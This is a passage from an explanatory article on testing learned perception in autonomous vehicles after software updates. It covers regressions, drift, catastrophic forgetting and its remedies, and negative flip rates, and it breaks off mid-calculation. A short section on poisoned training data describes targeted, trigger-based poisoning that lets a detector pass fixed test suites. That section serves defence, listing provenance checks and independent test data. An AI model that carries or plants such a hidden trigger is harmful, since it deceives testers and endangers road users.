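# Testing Learned Perception in Autonomous Vehicles After Deployment

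## How a vehicle's perception is built, updated and tested

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates for part or all of a trip. Engineers classify these vehicles by how much of the driving they leave to a human. At Level 2, the software handles steering and speed while a driver supervises and stays responsible. Tesla sells Level 2 software to private owners. At Level 4, nobody in the car has to supervise, as long as the car stays within certain roads and conditions. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs Level 4 cars in several American cities. Its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

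All these vehicles depend on a perception system, the part of the driving software that turns camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects, signs, lanes and free space. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar does so with radio waves. Other parts of the software predict what the listed objects will do and plan a path among them. If a stop sign is missing from both the list and the car's map, the software will not plan a stop for it.

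Developers train neural networks for perception on examples instead of writing the rules by hand, and they keep replacing those networks after the cars enter service. A new version can do better on average and still miss a sign that the previous version recognised. Roads also change, which can cause failures even when the software stays the same. Testing after deployment is meant to find both kinds of failure before they cause a crash.

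### From a camera frame to an object list

A car's computer stores each frame from the front camera as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (the strengths of red, green and blue). A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels therefore contains about 6.2 million numbers. A network called a detector finds objects in the frame by passing these numbers through many layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored ones, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger shapes, such as a red octagon on a pole.

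Many detectors first produce thousands of candidate boxes, each with a score for every class of object. One box might score 0.91 for "stop sign" and 0.03 for "yield sign". The software drops boxes whose best score falls below a threshold, say 0.5. If several boxes cover the same object, it keeps the one with the highest score. The remaining boxes make up the object list for that frame.

A single camera judges distance poorly, which is one reason to add other sensors. In Waymo's vehicles, lidar measures three-dimensional geometry, cameras capture the wording of signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain and fog. The car also uses a stored high-definition map, which frees the onboard computer to process whatever is new. Waymo gives the example of a temporary stop sign, which the car can detect only with its sensors.

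Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes more of the internal design. A network called the Sensor Fusion Encoder merges camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that later stages use directly. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. In *ML at Waymo*, Tsui (2026) presented a pipeline diagram at an engineering conference that follows the same route from sensors to driving actions.

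Some designs have no object list. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. A tester can judge the steering but has no object list to check for the stop sign. Waymo keeps explicit objects in its design partly to allow such checks.

Training fixes the weights. Each training frame carries a label, the correct answer, which usually comes from a human annotator who has drawn a box around the sign and named it. The training program runs the detector on the frame, computes an error E that grows with the gap between output and label, and shifts every weight w a little in the direction that shrinks the error:

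w_new = w_old − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small step size, and the program repeats the step over a very large number of frames. Stop signs have no private set of weights. The same weights help to recognise lorries and cyclists, so training on new material also moves the answers on old material. (In its severe form this is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data without the old.)

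The detector's weights do not change during ordinary driving, so a car can misread the same sign every morning for a year without improving. According to ASME's *Self-Driving Cars Could Soon Have Their Own Special Memories*, the main problem with current detection networks is that they do not store what the sensors pick up, however often the car repeats a route.

### Who changes the weights, and where

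Waymo and Motional, both robotaxi developers, describe learning that takes place away from the car. Much writing on the subject nonetheless assumes that cars learn while they drive, and the developers' vocabulary encourages this assumption. Waymo writes of a Driver that learns from its own experience, and Motional named its system the Continuous Learning Framework.

Motional's older description is more concrete than Waymo's. Engineers search the fleet's driving logs for a rare situation, such as a pedestrian half hidden between parked cars. Human annotators label the scenes in which detection went wrong. Once there are enough examples, the engineers retrain the models and test them on a dedicated pedestrian set and on the overall set. The models return to the vehicles only if both results have improved. In Waymo's 2026 account, the steps come in the same order but at a much larger scale,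 labelling is automatic, and simulation and a safety review follow.

Waymo trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a car, and then distils them into smaller "student" models for the vehicle by training the small models to reproduce the large ones' behaviour. The student may not match the teacher exactly, so testers cannot assume from a good result for the teacher that the student will do well on a particular sign. Waymo does not say explicitly that the weights stay frozen on the road, but it insists that an improved Driver goes out only after the safety review, and a car that changed its own weights would be running an unreviewed version.

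Developers usually send new versions to the cars by radio link, often to the whole fleet, in an over-the-air update. Tesla released city driving assistance in China this way in December 2026. According to The Standard's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough*, Tesla planned to activate the functions in batches and excluded cars built before 2023. Global Times' *Tesla to roll out driver-assistance features in China* lists two software version numbers for the same rollout. A fleet can therefore run several versions at once, which makes a test result hard to interpret without the version number of the software tested.

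A developer can also tune a model for one city or market. Waymo's *Safe routine ready autonomous driving in new cities* (2025) describes how the company compares its performance in each new city with a proven baseline, refines the software where local driving requires it, and includes the refinements in its regular releases. Waymo says each new city needs fewer refinements. This looks more like one product updated for local conditions than a separate model for every city, though the description does not rule out local weights.

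Tesla has talked about local weights more openly. In Rev's transcript *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Elon Musk calls a "localized parameter set" increasingly likely, especially for snowy regions. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's self-driving software, compared the idea to a mixture of experts, a single model in which different groups of weights specialise in different tasks, and stressed that the general approach remained. The Standard describes a China-specific product. DonanımHaber's *Tesla, FSD için Çin'de yapay zeka eğitim merkezi açtı* reports that Tesla has a working training centre in China, and that Chinese law forbids the transfer of local driving data to the company's American one. Software for a single national market is therefore in commercial use, and weights trained for that market are likely but unconfirmed. Each variant with its own local weights needs its own test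 run.

Adapting perception models on the vehicle itself is still a research topic. *AdaptAV* (2024) illustrates the motive with a street scene in which the car's small detector misses several important objects that a larger network finds. According to the paper, the usual remedy is to collect data, retrain the model, and install it at a service visit or over the air, which takes considerable time and money. A patent, *On-vehicle driving behavior modelling*, claims a method in which the car trains a second model while the first is still running, but a patent is not evidence of a product, and this one covers driving behaviour rather than object recognition. Neither Waymo nor Motional describes a car in service whose perception weights change on the road, and Tesla's China release came as a download.

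Central retraining followed by an over-the-air update is therefore the commercial pattern to plan for. It makes testing much easier, because if ten thousand cars carry identical weights, one run in a data centre covers the model in all of them, whereas cars that adapted individually would each need their own test. Differences in sensors and computers still have to be checked separately.

### Three causes of a missed sign

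When a car drives past a sign that it should have recognised, the cause may be a performance regression, drift or an original weakness.

A performance regression is the loss, after an update, of something the system could do before. For example, after a developer retrains a detector to recognise a new family of roadworks signs, it might no longer recognise a stop sign half covered by leaves, even though the sign and the light are the same and only the weights have changed.

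Drift occurs when the world or the sensors change but the model's weights do not. For example, a city might replace its printed speed-limit signs with LED panels. The panels flicker, so some camera frames capture only half of a digit, and the detector reads fewer speed limits correctly than it did before.

An original weakness is one the detector has had since its first version, such as a failure to recognise stop signs covered in wet snow that nobody noticed until the first winter. Developers know of some such weaknesses and warn about them. Global Times reports that Tesla warned, at the launch in China, that the system may fail to recognise traffic lights and road signs accurately.

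All three look alike from the roadside. To tell them apart, a tester needs the earlier weights and comparable pictures from before and after:

| Cause | Earlier version, earlier picture | Earlier version, current picture | Current version, current picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance regression | recognises the sign | recognises the sign | misses it |
| Drift (no update) | recognises the sign | misses it | misses it |
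| Original weakness | misses it | misses it | misses it |

Without the earlier weights, a developer can only guess at the cause of a failure. *Uncertainty Guided Never Ending Learning to Drive* (Lai, 2024) gives the example of a developer who gathers data on a difficult situation, retrains from scratch, and then finds that the new version has trouble with a puddle or a rock. This could be a performance regression, but it could equally be an original weakness that was only noticed later. The developer can find out which by running the old version on the same puddle. Real failures can also have more than one cause, for instance when an update and a new sign design arrive in the same month.

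### The conditions a test has to cover

Whether a missed sign counts as a failure depends on where the car is supposed to drive. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system has approval to operate. This domain expands as the software develops. Waymo (2023) announced a release that equipped its cars for heavier fog, and Quartz (2026) describes the company's training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York to prepare for snow ahead of service in Denver. The same detector's inability to recognise snow-covered signs would matter in Denver but hardly at all in Phoenix, where snow is rare.

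The arithmetic of risk shows the same dependence. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates risk by adding up, over all scenarios in the operational design domain, the probability of a crash, its consequences and the exposure:

R = Σ pᵢ · cᵢ · eᵢ

For scenario i, pᵢ is the chance of a crash when the scenario occurs, cᵢ is the severity of the crash, and eᵢ is how often the car meets the scenario. An update changes the p terms. A move to a snowier city changes the e terms and adds new scenarios to the sum, so the total can rise even if the perception model's weights stay the same. European law accounts for this in part. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds that EU Regulation 2022/1426 ties the criteria for acceptable risk to the operational design domain, but UN Regulation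 157 does not.

### Why a pass before release does not carry over

A test result applies only to the weights and inputs that were tested. In conventional software, an engineer can often show that a change to the parking code does not affect the sign-reading code, and so avoid retesting everything. Engineers can seldom show this for neural networks, and the trend towards fewer, larger models makes it harder. Waymo, for example, has moved to such models from many specialised modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights. The larger models are more capable and easier to maintain, but retraining one for a single purpose can change weights that serve many others.

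A pass on an earlier version is still some evidence about the new one, because successive versions usually share most of their training data and most answers stay the same after an update. To find out which answers changed, a developer has to run the old cases again on the new version.

A few weeks of road driving cannot reliably show whether a new software version is better than the last. On the Tesla earnings call, Elluswamy said that test cars in Austin could go many days without a critical intervention, so that "you can't easily know whether you're improving or regressing". Musk gave a round figure of one accident or intervention per 10,000 miles. If such events occur at random, a car with that rate has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000 miles without one. A version with twice the rate still has about a 14 per cent chance, so a clean run of that length barely distinguishes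 the two.

Stored tests are quicker, but they have limits, which Ul Haq and colleagues measured using three open-source networks that steer from camera images. In "offline" testing, they fed each network prepared images and compared its output with the expected steering angle. In "online" testing, the network steered a simulated car, so each error changed the next image. Over more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, large offline errors always went with severe safety violations online. But many violations also occurred without any large offline error, because small errors accumulated as the car drove on. The team looked for conditions under which offline testing could replace online testing, but found none that predicted agreement between the two with a probability above 71 per cent.

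These networks steered directly and produced no object list, so the figures do not apply to a modern perception system, though the asymmetry probably does. A failure in a stored test suite is worth taking seriously, but a pass does not show what happens when a sign drops out of the object list for a few frames at a critical moment.

Before release, testers run a candidate model on data they already have to help decide whether to release it. Once the cars are in service, the version under test is already carrying passengers. Periodic tests run the test suite at set intervals or after set events, such as an update or a change in road signs, and testers have to keep adding pictures of current roads. The fleet supplies new data every day, nearly all of it unlabeled. It can also try out a candidate in shadow mode, where the new model runs on live sensor data but does not control the car. *Expanding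 the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes Waymo's safety process in similar terms, with monitoring throughout the product's life and newly found hazards reported back to development.

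## Why a recogniser loses earlier abilities as it learns

A detector uses shared weights to recognise different signs, so training it on new signs also changes its answers on old ones. If the new training data contains no stop signs, the training program does not measure how those changes affect stop sign recognition. The resulting loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can be demonstrated in a model with only two weights.

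### Forgetting in a model with two weights

The model predicts ŷ = w1·x1 + w2·x2, and both weights start at 0.5. In the old case the inputs are (1,1) and the right answer is 1, which is what the model gives. The developer now wants the answer 0 for a new case with inputs (1,0), where the model gives 0.5. Training on the new case alone uses the error

E = ½(ŷ − 0)² = ½·w1²

The slope of E is w1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, because x2 is 0. With a step size of 0.1, each training step therefore multiplies w1 by 0.9 and leaves w2 alone:

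| Training steps | w1 | w2 | New case (should be 0) | Old case (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The model now gets the new case right and the old one wrong. The weights (0,1) would get both right, giving 0 for the new case and 1 for the old. Training did not reach them because E contains no term for the old case, so changing w2 does not change E. With the old case included, the error becomes ½·w1² + ½(w1 + w2 − 1)². When w1 starts to fall, the second term grows, so training raises w2 and ends at (0,1).

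Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989, while using small networks to model human memory. They trained a network on 17 sums involving the number one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on 17 sums involving the number two. After a single round of the new sums, the network could no longer do the old ones, and its answers got worse even on 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets. Changing the step size, adding units to the middle layer and freezing some weights did not solve the problem. Roger Ratcliff found the same abrupt loss in models of recognition memory in 1990, and it occurred in larger networks too.

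### Experiments with detectors and driving images

Modern detectors, which have millions of weights, forget in the same way. In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions*, Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker (2025) trained a detector on simulated daytime street scenes and then on night scenes only. They measured its mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds objects, names them correctly and raises few false alarms. After the night training, the detector scored 35.29 on night scenes, slightly better than one trained only on night scenes, but its daytime score fell by about a fifth, from 36.23 to 28.76. A detector trained on both sets together scored 36.41 by day and 34.24 at night, so the network had enough capacity for both.

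The team also trained a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, on five simulated conditions in sequence. Here the score measures how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones, again out of 100. At the end of the sequence, the network scored 84.19 on overcast scenes, level with a model trained only on them. On night scenes it scored 29.48, compared with 77.77 for a dedicated model. It lost only 8.79 points on clear daytime scenes. The rain, fog and overcast scenes were all in daylight, so training on them probably helped maintain the network's daytime ability but not its night-time ability. A developer who ships several daylight updates in a row should therefore watch the night slices most closely.

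The loss also occurs when the training images are real photographs. On Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in good daytime conditions, the score fell from 61.53 to 41.60 after further training on real scenes of night, snow, rain and fog. Extensive earlier training does not prevent the loss. *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026) reports a noticeable drop for SAM, a segmentation model already trained on a very large image collection, when training moved from the Berkeley Deep Drive images to Indian ones.

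Learning new classes usually causes more forgetting than learning new conditions. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found less forgetting when the list of classes stayed fixed, and attributes the difference to confusion between classes that the model never saw in the same round of training. In *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on 19 classes of object in general photographs, then on a 20th class alone. Its mAP on the first 19 was then 12.0, compared with 76.4 for a detector trained on all 20 at once.

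Younes, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) report a complete loss of earlier abilities in *Detection of Autonomous Shuttles in Urban Traffic Images Using Adaptive Residual Context*. They took YOLO11, a widely used detector trained on everyday photographs, and continued its training on 3,120 images of autonomous shuttles, mostly for use with fixed traffic cameras. The detector learned to find shuttles, but its mAP on the original classes fell from 63.7 to 0. The zero needs some caution because the usual YOLO training software builds new class outputs when the class list changes, so the old classes may have had no output left. An experiment in *DuET* (2025) suggests how much this can matter. Using a special output layer for added classes raised the share of old ability retained from 0.75 to 24.75 per cent, before any other remedy was applied.

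Wu and colleagues also looked for the part of the detector that forgets. In their two-stage detector, the first stage proposes boxes that may contain an object, and the second names the object and adjusts the box. They added classes in four rounds, then gave the first-round detector the boxes proposed by the fourth-round one. Its mAP on the first classes fell only from 77.4 to 76.1, so the later detector was still proposing suitable boxes for those classes. Next they kept the boxes fixed and changed which detector supplied the class names. The score stayed almost level from round to round with the first detector's names, but fell quickly with the later detectors' own names. They say the reason is unclear, but suspect that classes compete with each other in a way that box positions do not.

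If the same holds for road signs, an updated detector may still draw a box around a stop sign but label it as something else, or give it a score too low for the box to be kept. A test that counts boxes without checking their labels would miss the wrong label. The experiment covered only one type of detector on general photographs, and other designs may forget in different ways.

### Old objects learned as background

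Street pictures contain more than the object the developer collected them for. A photograph of a new roadworks sign may also show a stop sign, and if the annotators were told to label only the new signs, the stop sign has no box. The training program then counts every detection of the stop sign as a false alarm and lowers its score. This does more harm than leaving stop signs out of the pictures, because it trains the detector to ignore them. *Better Matching, Less Forgetting* (2026) calls this problem by its established name, background shift.

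Mixing old pictures into the training data, known as replay, helps only partly. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) argues that replay cannot solve the problem by itself, because the recogniser still learns the wrong lesson from new pictures, in which the old classes are unlabelled. *Index-Aligned Query Distillation for Transformer-based Incremental Object Detection* (2025) points out that the stored old pictures also have no labels for the new classes.

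The usual fix is to run the previous detector on the new pictures and add its confident detections as labels, called pseudo-labels. *Parameterized Prompt for Incremental Object Detection* (2025) describes a version that uses a detection as a pseudo-label if its highest class score exceeds a set threshold. This costs far less than having annotators relabel every picture, but it leaves out objects that the previous detector missed or detected with low confidence.

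Missing labels explain only part of the loss. Wu and colleagues used pseudo-labels to fill in missing labels even in their baseline, but after four rounds of five classes each, it scored only 46.6 on the first five classes, compared with 73.6 for joint training.

### Remedies and what they cost

Younes and colleagues compared several remedies on the same task, which makes their results a convenient starting point:

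| Training method | Original classes (mAP) | Shuttles (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector, no update | 63.7 | 0.0 |
| New data only | 0.0 | 47.4 |
| Old and new data together | 60.2 | 47.6 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 51.8 | 40.3 |
| Distillation from the old model | 59.0 | 46.8 |
| Old branch frozen, new branch added | 62.6 | 47.3 |

The paper reports one result per method, with no repeat runs, so differences of about a point may be chance. The weight penalty did worse by too wide a margin to dismiss as chance.

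**Replay of old data** puts old cases back into the training error. The developer can train on all the old data again, which requires enough storage and computing time, or keep only a sample. In *MARIODAGGER*, a method for training a simulated car to steer, Kamrani, Elers and colleagues fill a buffer with k examples, then admit the n-th example with probability k/n, replacing a random one already there. Every example seen so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer.

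A buffer that gives every frame an equal chance of being kept will hold mostly common situations. If a half-covered stop sign appears in one frame out of 10,000, a random buffer of 512 frames has only about a 5 per cent chance of containing one. A developer who wants to protect rare cases has to choose them deliberately.

Using generated pictures in place of real ones made forgetting worse in the one driving experiment that tried this. Muralidhara and colleagues produced 2,975 artificial street scenes, had the old model label them, and mixed them into the training on bad weather and darkness. The network then scored 29.94 on the original Cityscapes photographs, compared with 41.60 when nothing was done to prevent forgetting. The team attributes the extra loss to unrealistic images and wrong labels in some of the artificial scenes.

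**Penalties on weight change** need almost no old data. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, adds a term to the error for each weight:

E = E_new + Σ (λ/2)·Fᵢ·(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the weight before the update, Fᵢ estimates how much the old answers depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer has to store a copy of the old weights and an importance value for each weight.

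The two-weight model shows the limit of this method. Both weights matter equally to the old case, so both have F = 1. With λ = 1, training on the new case ends at w1 = 0.25 and w2 = 0.5. The model then outputs 0.25 instead of 0 on the new case, and 0.75 instead of 1 on the old one. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it does not account for how a rise in w2 could offset the fall in w1. The penalty also gave a poor compromise in the shuttle experiment, with the lowest shuttle score of all the updated detectors and a loss of 11.9 points on the original classes.

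**Gradient projection** avoids this by removing from each update the part that would change the old answers. In the two-weight model, the old answer stays at 1 only if w1 falls by the same amount that w2 rises. Training along that line ends exactly at (0,1). In a real network, the old inputs rule out many directions of change, and each update leaves fewer for the next.

Wu and colleagues combined projection with stored averages of each class's internal features, which take much less space than pictures. They trained a detector on general photographs of 70 classes, then on 10 more. On a stricter version of mAP, it scored 36.5 over all 80 classes, compared with 36.7 for joint training and 5.6 for training on new data alone. When they instead started with 10 classes and added 10 more one at a time, the detector fell further behind joint training, with a final score of 62.5 against 76.4. Small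 losses had accumulated over the ten updates, so a good result after one update is weak evidence of how well detection will hold up in a fleet that receives many.

**Distillation from the old model** keeps a frozen copy of the previous version, runs both versions on the new pictures, and penalises differences between their outputs. Waymo's distillation copies a large model into a small one, but here the model copied is the earlier release. *STAR-IOD* (2026) traces the use of this method against forgetting in detectors to 2017. The method requires a second network to run throughout training, and it protects only the abilities that the new pictures exercise. If no new picture contains anything like a stop sign, the old model's outputs carry little information about stop signs.

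The constraint also slows new learning. *Re-examining Distillation For Continual Object Detection* (2022) compared the two methods on real driving images that moved from clear city streets to motorways, night and rain. Just after learning new conditions, a detector trained with a common form of distillation scored lower on them than one trained without any protection. Muralidhara and colleagues got a worse result with a method that combined distillation with a partly frozen network. It scored 37.62 on the old photographs and 36.24 on the new ones, where a dedicated model scored 59.53. More elaborate combinations do better. *DuET* retained about 88 per cent of earlier ability in a test that changed both the classes and the weather.

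**Added capacity** keeps the old weights unchanged and adds new ones for the new task. In the shuttle detector, a frozen branch still detects the original classes while a new branch detects shuttles. The detector lost 1.1 points, the smallest loss in the comparison. Muralidhara and colleagues trained a separate network for each driving condition. Small additional networks reconstruct the incoming image, and the most accurate reconstruction determines which condition applies. This method always distinguished Cityscapes from the bad-weather photographs, so nothing was lost. With five simulated conditions, it was right 77 per cent of the time, but the mistakes did little harm because the confused conditions resembled each other.

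The choice took 3 to 6 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, and a car's computer may need longer. Storage is a bigger problem because every condition needs its own network, and combinations such as rain at night on a motorway quickly increase the number of conditions.

A related method that needs fewer resources is the adapter, a small set of trainable weights inserted into a frozen network. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) proposes one for vision-language models that developers fine-tune for driving, and reports that it substantially reduces forgetting. Freezing the original weights does not by itself prevent forgetting, because the adapter changes the signals that pass through the network and can make previously correct answers wrong.

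*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports this loss in planners, which choose the car's path from a list of objects. Its figures do not transfer directly to perception, but the question of whether an update beats the version already in service applies to both. The researchers updated two planners on seven groups of recorded driving, one group after another, and scored them in simulation from 0 to 1. One planner's score fell from 0.823 to 0.318 after all seven updates with adapters alone. With 512 stored examples from each completed group, it finished at 0.828 but had 19 per cent more training examples to process.

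Most of the damage came from training on scenes labelled as stationary. The damage remained when the planner trained on this group last, but the next update largely undid it when another group followed. An ability can therefore disappear in one release and return in the next, and a developer who tests only every third release may never notice.

None of the 24 main training runs produced a planner measurably better than the one in service. The first set of test scenarios was too small to reveal modest gains, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with 630 scenarios. The planner trained with stored examples scored 0.820 on these, down from 0.851 before the updates. Joint training on all seven groups did not beat the original score either. Replaying stored examples had prevented a collapse, but the developer would have had no reason to release the update.

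### Losses that remain when the old data is kept

A large developer can usually keep its old data and retrain on all of it. This removes the main condition for catastrophic forgetting, but the recogniser can still lose individual abilities for other reasons.

**Chance in training** is one cause. When a developer retrains from scratch, a random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs with different seeds can reach the same average score but fail on different pictures. Li and colleagues compared pairs of planners that had the same starting point, method and training data, and differed only in the seed. The pass-or-fail results within a pair differed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. Runs that also start from different random weights can differ at least as much.

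Adding new classes can make a recogniser misclassify objects from the old classes that it used to get right, even when the training set still contains all the old pictures. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained one image classifier on some of the classes in ImageNet, a large photo collection, and independently trained another on all of them. On 9.15 per cent of the old-class test images, the first classifier was right and the second was wrong, an error called a negative flip. In another comparison, the new model had a lower overall error on the old classes (22.32 per cent, down from 25.55), but 6.14 per cent of the images were still negative flips.

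Ricci and colleagues explain the loss by shrinking margins. The margin is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a stop sign 4.0 for "stop sign" and 2.5 for the nearest rival, "no-entry sign", so the margin is 1.5. If the developer adds a class for hand-held stop paddles and the same picture scores 3.6 for that class, the margin shrinks to 0.4, and a small change in the weights can change the answer. Ricci and colleagues trained a model to keep the old margins, using both the old model and an independent new one as guides. This cut the 9.15 per cent to about 6, but the developer has to train an additional network for every update.

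**A change in data balance** can also weaken an earlier ability, even if the developer deletes no data. The training program averages the error over many frames, so common situations have the most influence on the weights. If night-time stop signs appear in 20,000 of a million frames, they make up 2 per cent of the training data. Adding three million frames of daytime motorway reduces that share to 0.5 per cent. The night frames' influence on the average update then falls to a quarter, unless the program samples them more often to compensate.

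The size of the objects in training images can affect forgetting, as well as their number. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) examines drone detectors for thermal images and identifies a shift in object sizes between training sets as a main cause of forgetting. Drones against the sky differ greatly from road signs, but a developer could produce a similar shift by adding many pictures of large, nearby signs to a set of small, distant ones.

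**Changed label rules** can train the detector to give a different answer for the same picture. Annotators who once marked every vehicle as "vehicle" may later distinguish cars, buses and auto-rickshaws. If the developer does not relabel the old pictures, the old and new labels contradict each other. Muralidhara and colleagues met this problem when they combined Cityscapes, which has 19 classes, with an Indian driving dataset that has 26. For joint training, they mapped the Indian classes onto the 19 Cityscapes classes and ignored those without a counterpart. A model trained this way cannot report the ignored classes.

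A new labelling rule can also make a detector appear to lose an ability it still has. If annotators start to draw boxes around the sign without its pole, an updated detector will follow the new rule and fail test cases that still have the old boxes. The developer should look at some of the failed pictures before treating the result as a regression.

**Compression for the vehicle's chip** changes the model after training. To save memory and time, developers often store each weight as one of 256 levels instead of a 32-bit number. For weights between −1 and 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.008 apart, so rounding shifts a weight by up to 0.004. These shifts can add up over many layers. A clearly visible stop sign with a score of 0.91 will normally still be detected, but one with a score of 0.51 may drop to 0.49 and be missed if the threshold is 0.5. The signs the model loses therefore tend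 to be small, dark or partly covered, and the average score barely changes. Some developers also delete weights that seem unimportant, which carries the same risk. Test results from the data centre apply to the vehicle only if the test used the compressed model.

**Training on the model's own mistakes** can turn an occasional miss into a permanent one. Suppose the current detector gives a stop sign behind leaves a score of 0.4, and the labelling program keeps only detections above 0.5. The picture enters the next training set with no label on the sign, and training lowers the score further, perhaps to 0.2. The next version leaves more objects unlabelled in new pictures. The program also stores confident errors as correct labels, so training reinforces them. A stricter threshold reduces false labels but leaves more real objects unlabelled. Larger labelling models that don't have to fit in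 a car make fewer mistakes, but the vehicle's model learns the mistakes they make, so people still need to check a sample of the labels.

### Poisoned training data

The causes described so far are accidental, but in data poisoning someone deliberately adds or alters training examples so that the model learns a wrong answer. This could happen when a developer collects data from a whole fleet, buys datasets, employs outside annotators or starts from a model trained elsewhere. Crude poisoning lowers performance in general, so an ordinary test suite has a fair chance of detecting it. Targeted poisoning barely affects overall performance and causes an error only when a particular feature, known to the attacker, appears in the image.

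A fixed test suite can easily miss targeted poisoning, because the model still recognises ordinary stop signs and the suite contains none with the feature that triggers the error. Adding thousands more ordinary signs would not help. If the test pictures come from the same supplier as the training pictures, their labels may be wrong in the same way, and the model will pass by repeating the false answer. Comparing the model with its previous version helps only if that version was trained without the poisoned examples. If they were already in the first training set, both versions will make the same error, which is then an original weakness rather than a regression.

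Much of the protection therefore has to come before training. Developers can record the origin of every example, restrict who may change labels, and inspect samples from each new source. They can also get part of the test suite from people and suppliers who were not involved in producing the training data.

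## How a loss is measured when one model replaces another

To find out what an update has cost, a tester runs the old and the new model on the same labelled cases and compares their answers one by one. Average accuracy hides the cost, because gains on some cases cancel losses on others. Suppose a test suite contains 10,000 pictures of road signs. The old model reads 9,500 of them correctly and the new one 9,600:

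| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,350 | 150 |
| Old model wrong | 250 | 250 |

Accuracy has risen from 95 to 96 per cent, but the new model fails on 150 pictures that the old one read correctly. These are called negative flips, and the 250 pictures that only the new model reads correctly are called positive flips.

### Flip rates and forgetting

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, proposed judging updates to image classifiers by their negative flip rate (NFR), the share of test cases that turn from right to wrong. The positive flip rate (PFR) is the share that turn from wrong to right. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, connect both rates to forgetting, the fall in accuracy on old test data:

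NFR = 150 / 10,000 = 1.5%

PFR = 250 / 10,000 = 2.5%

Forgetting = NFR − PFR = −1.0%

Forgetting is negative here because accuracy rose. An update with 350 negative and 450 positive flips would also give forgetting of −1.0 per cent, although it would lose more than twice as many abilities.

The formula compares a new version with its immediate predecessor, whereas researchers usually measure forgetting against the best earlier version. The difference matters for a fleet that receives many updates. If version 4 stops recognizing a sign that version 3 recognized, and version 5 still misses it, comparing version 5 with version 4 shows no negative flip. A developer can catch the loss by keeping a list of every case that any released version has passed and checking each new version against it.

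Researchers also divide by different totals. Yan and colleagues divide by all test cases, as do Ghiani and colleagues. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide only by the cases that the old model got right, which in the example gives 150 / 9,500, or 1.6 per cent. The two rates differ more when the old model is weaker. If it had read only 5,000 pictures correctly, the same 150 flips would be 1.5 per cent of all cases but 3 per cent of those it got right. Ghiani and colleagues' definition is ambiguous because they describe their rate as a share of previously detected malware, but their formula divides by all the malware in the test data.

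A low NFR may simply reflect a low error rate. Yan and colleagues correct for this with the relative NFR, which divides the NFR by the rate to expect if the two models made their errors independently:

Relative NFR = NFR / ((1 − old error rate) · new error rate) = 0.015 / (0.95 · 0.04) ≈ 0.39

Independent errors would have produced 380 negative flips in the example, and the update produced 150.

Some flips occur even when the developer makes no substantive change. Yan and colleagues compared two large classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. Both scored 78.3 per cent on ImageNet, but their results differed on 10.4 per cent of the pictures. Replacing one with the other would therefore produce an NFR of about 5.2 per cent with no gain in accuracy.

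A new model can also be worse than the old one on a picture that both identify correctly, if small, deliberate changes to the picture make the new model fail but not the old one. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) counts such cases as robustness negative flips.

### Telling a loss from chance

Suppose the suite includes a slice of 200 stop signs at night. The old model recognised 180 of them and the new one recognises 170, with 14 negative and 4 positive flips. The slice makes up 2 per cent of the suite but contains 9 per cent of its negative flips.

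A test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947 helps to judge whether this is chance. It uses only the cases on which the two models disagree. If the update made night stop signs neither easier nor harder overall, each of the 18 flips was as likely to be positive as negative, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4. Of the 262,144 possible sequences of 18 tosses, 4,048 contain at least 14 heads and another 4,048 contain at least 14 tails:

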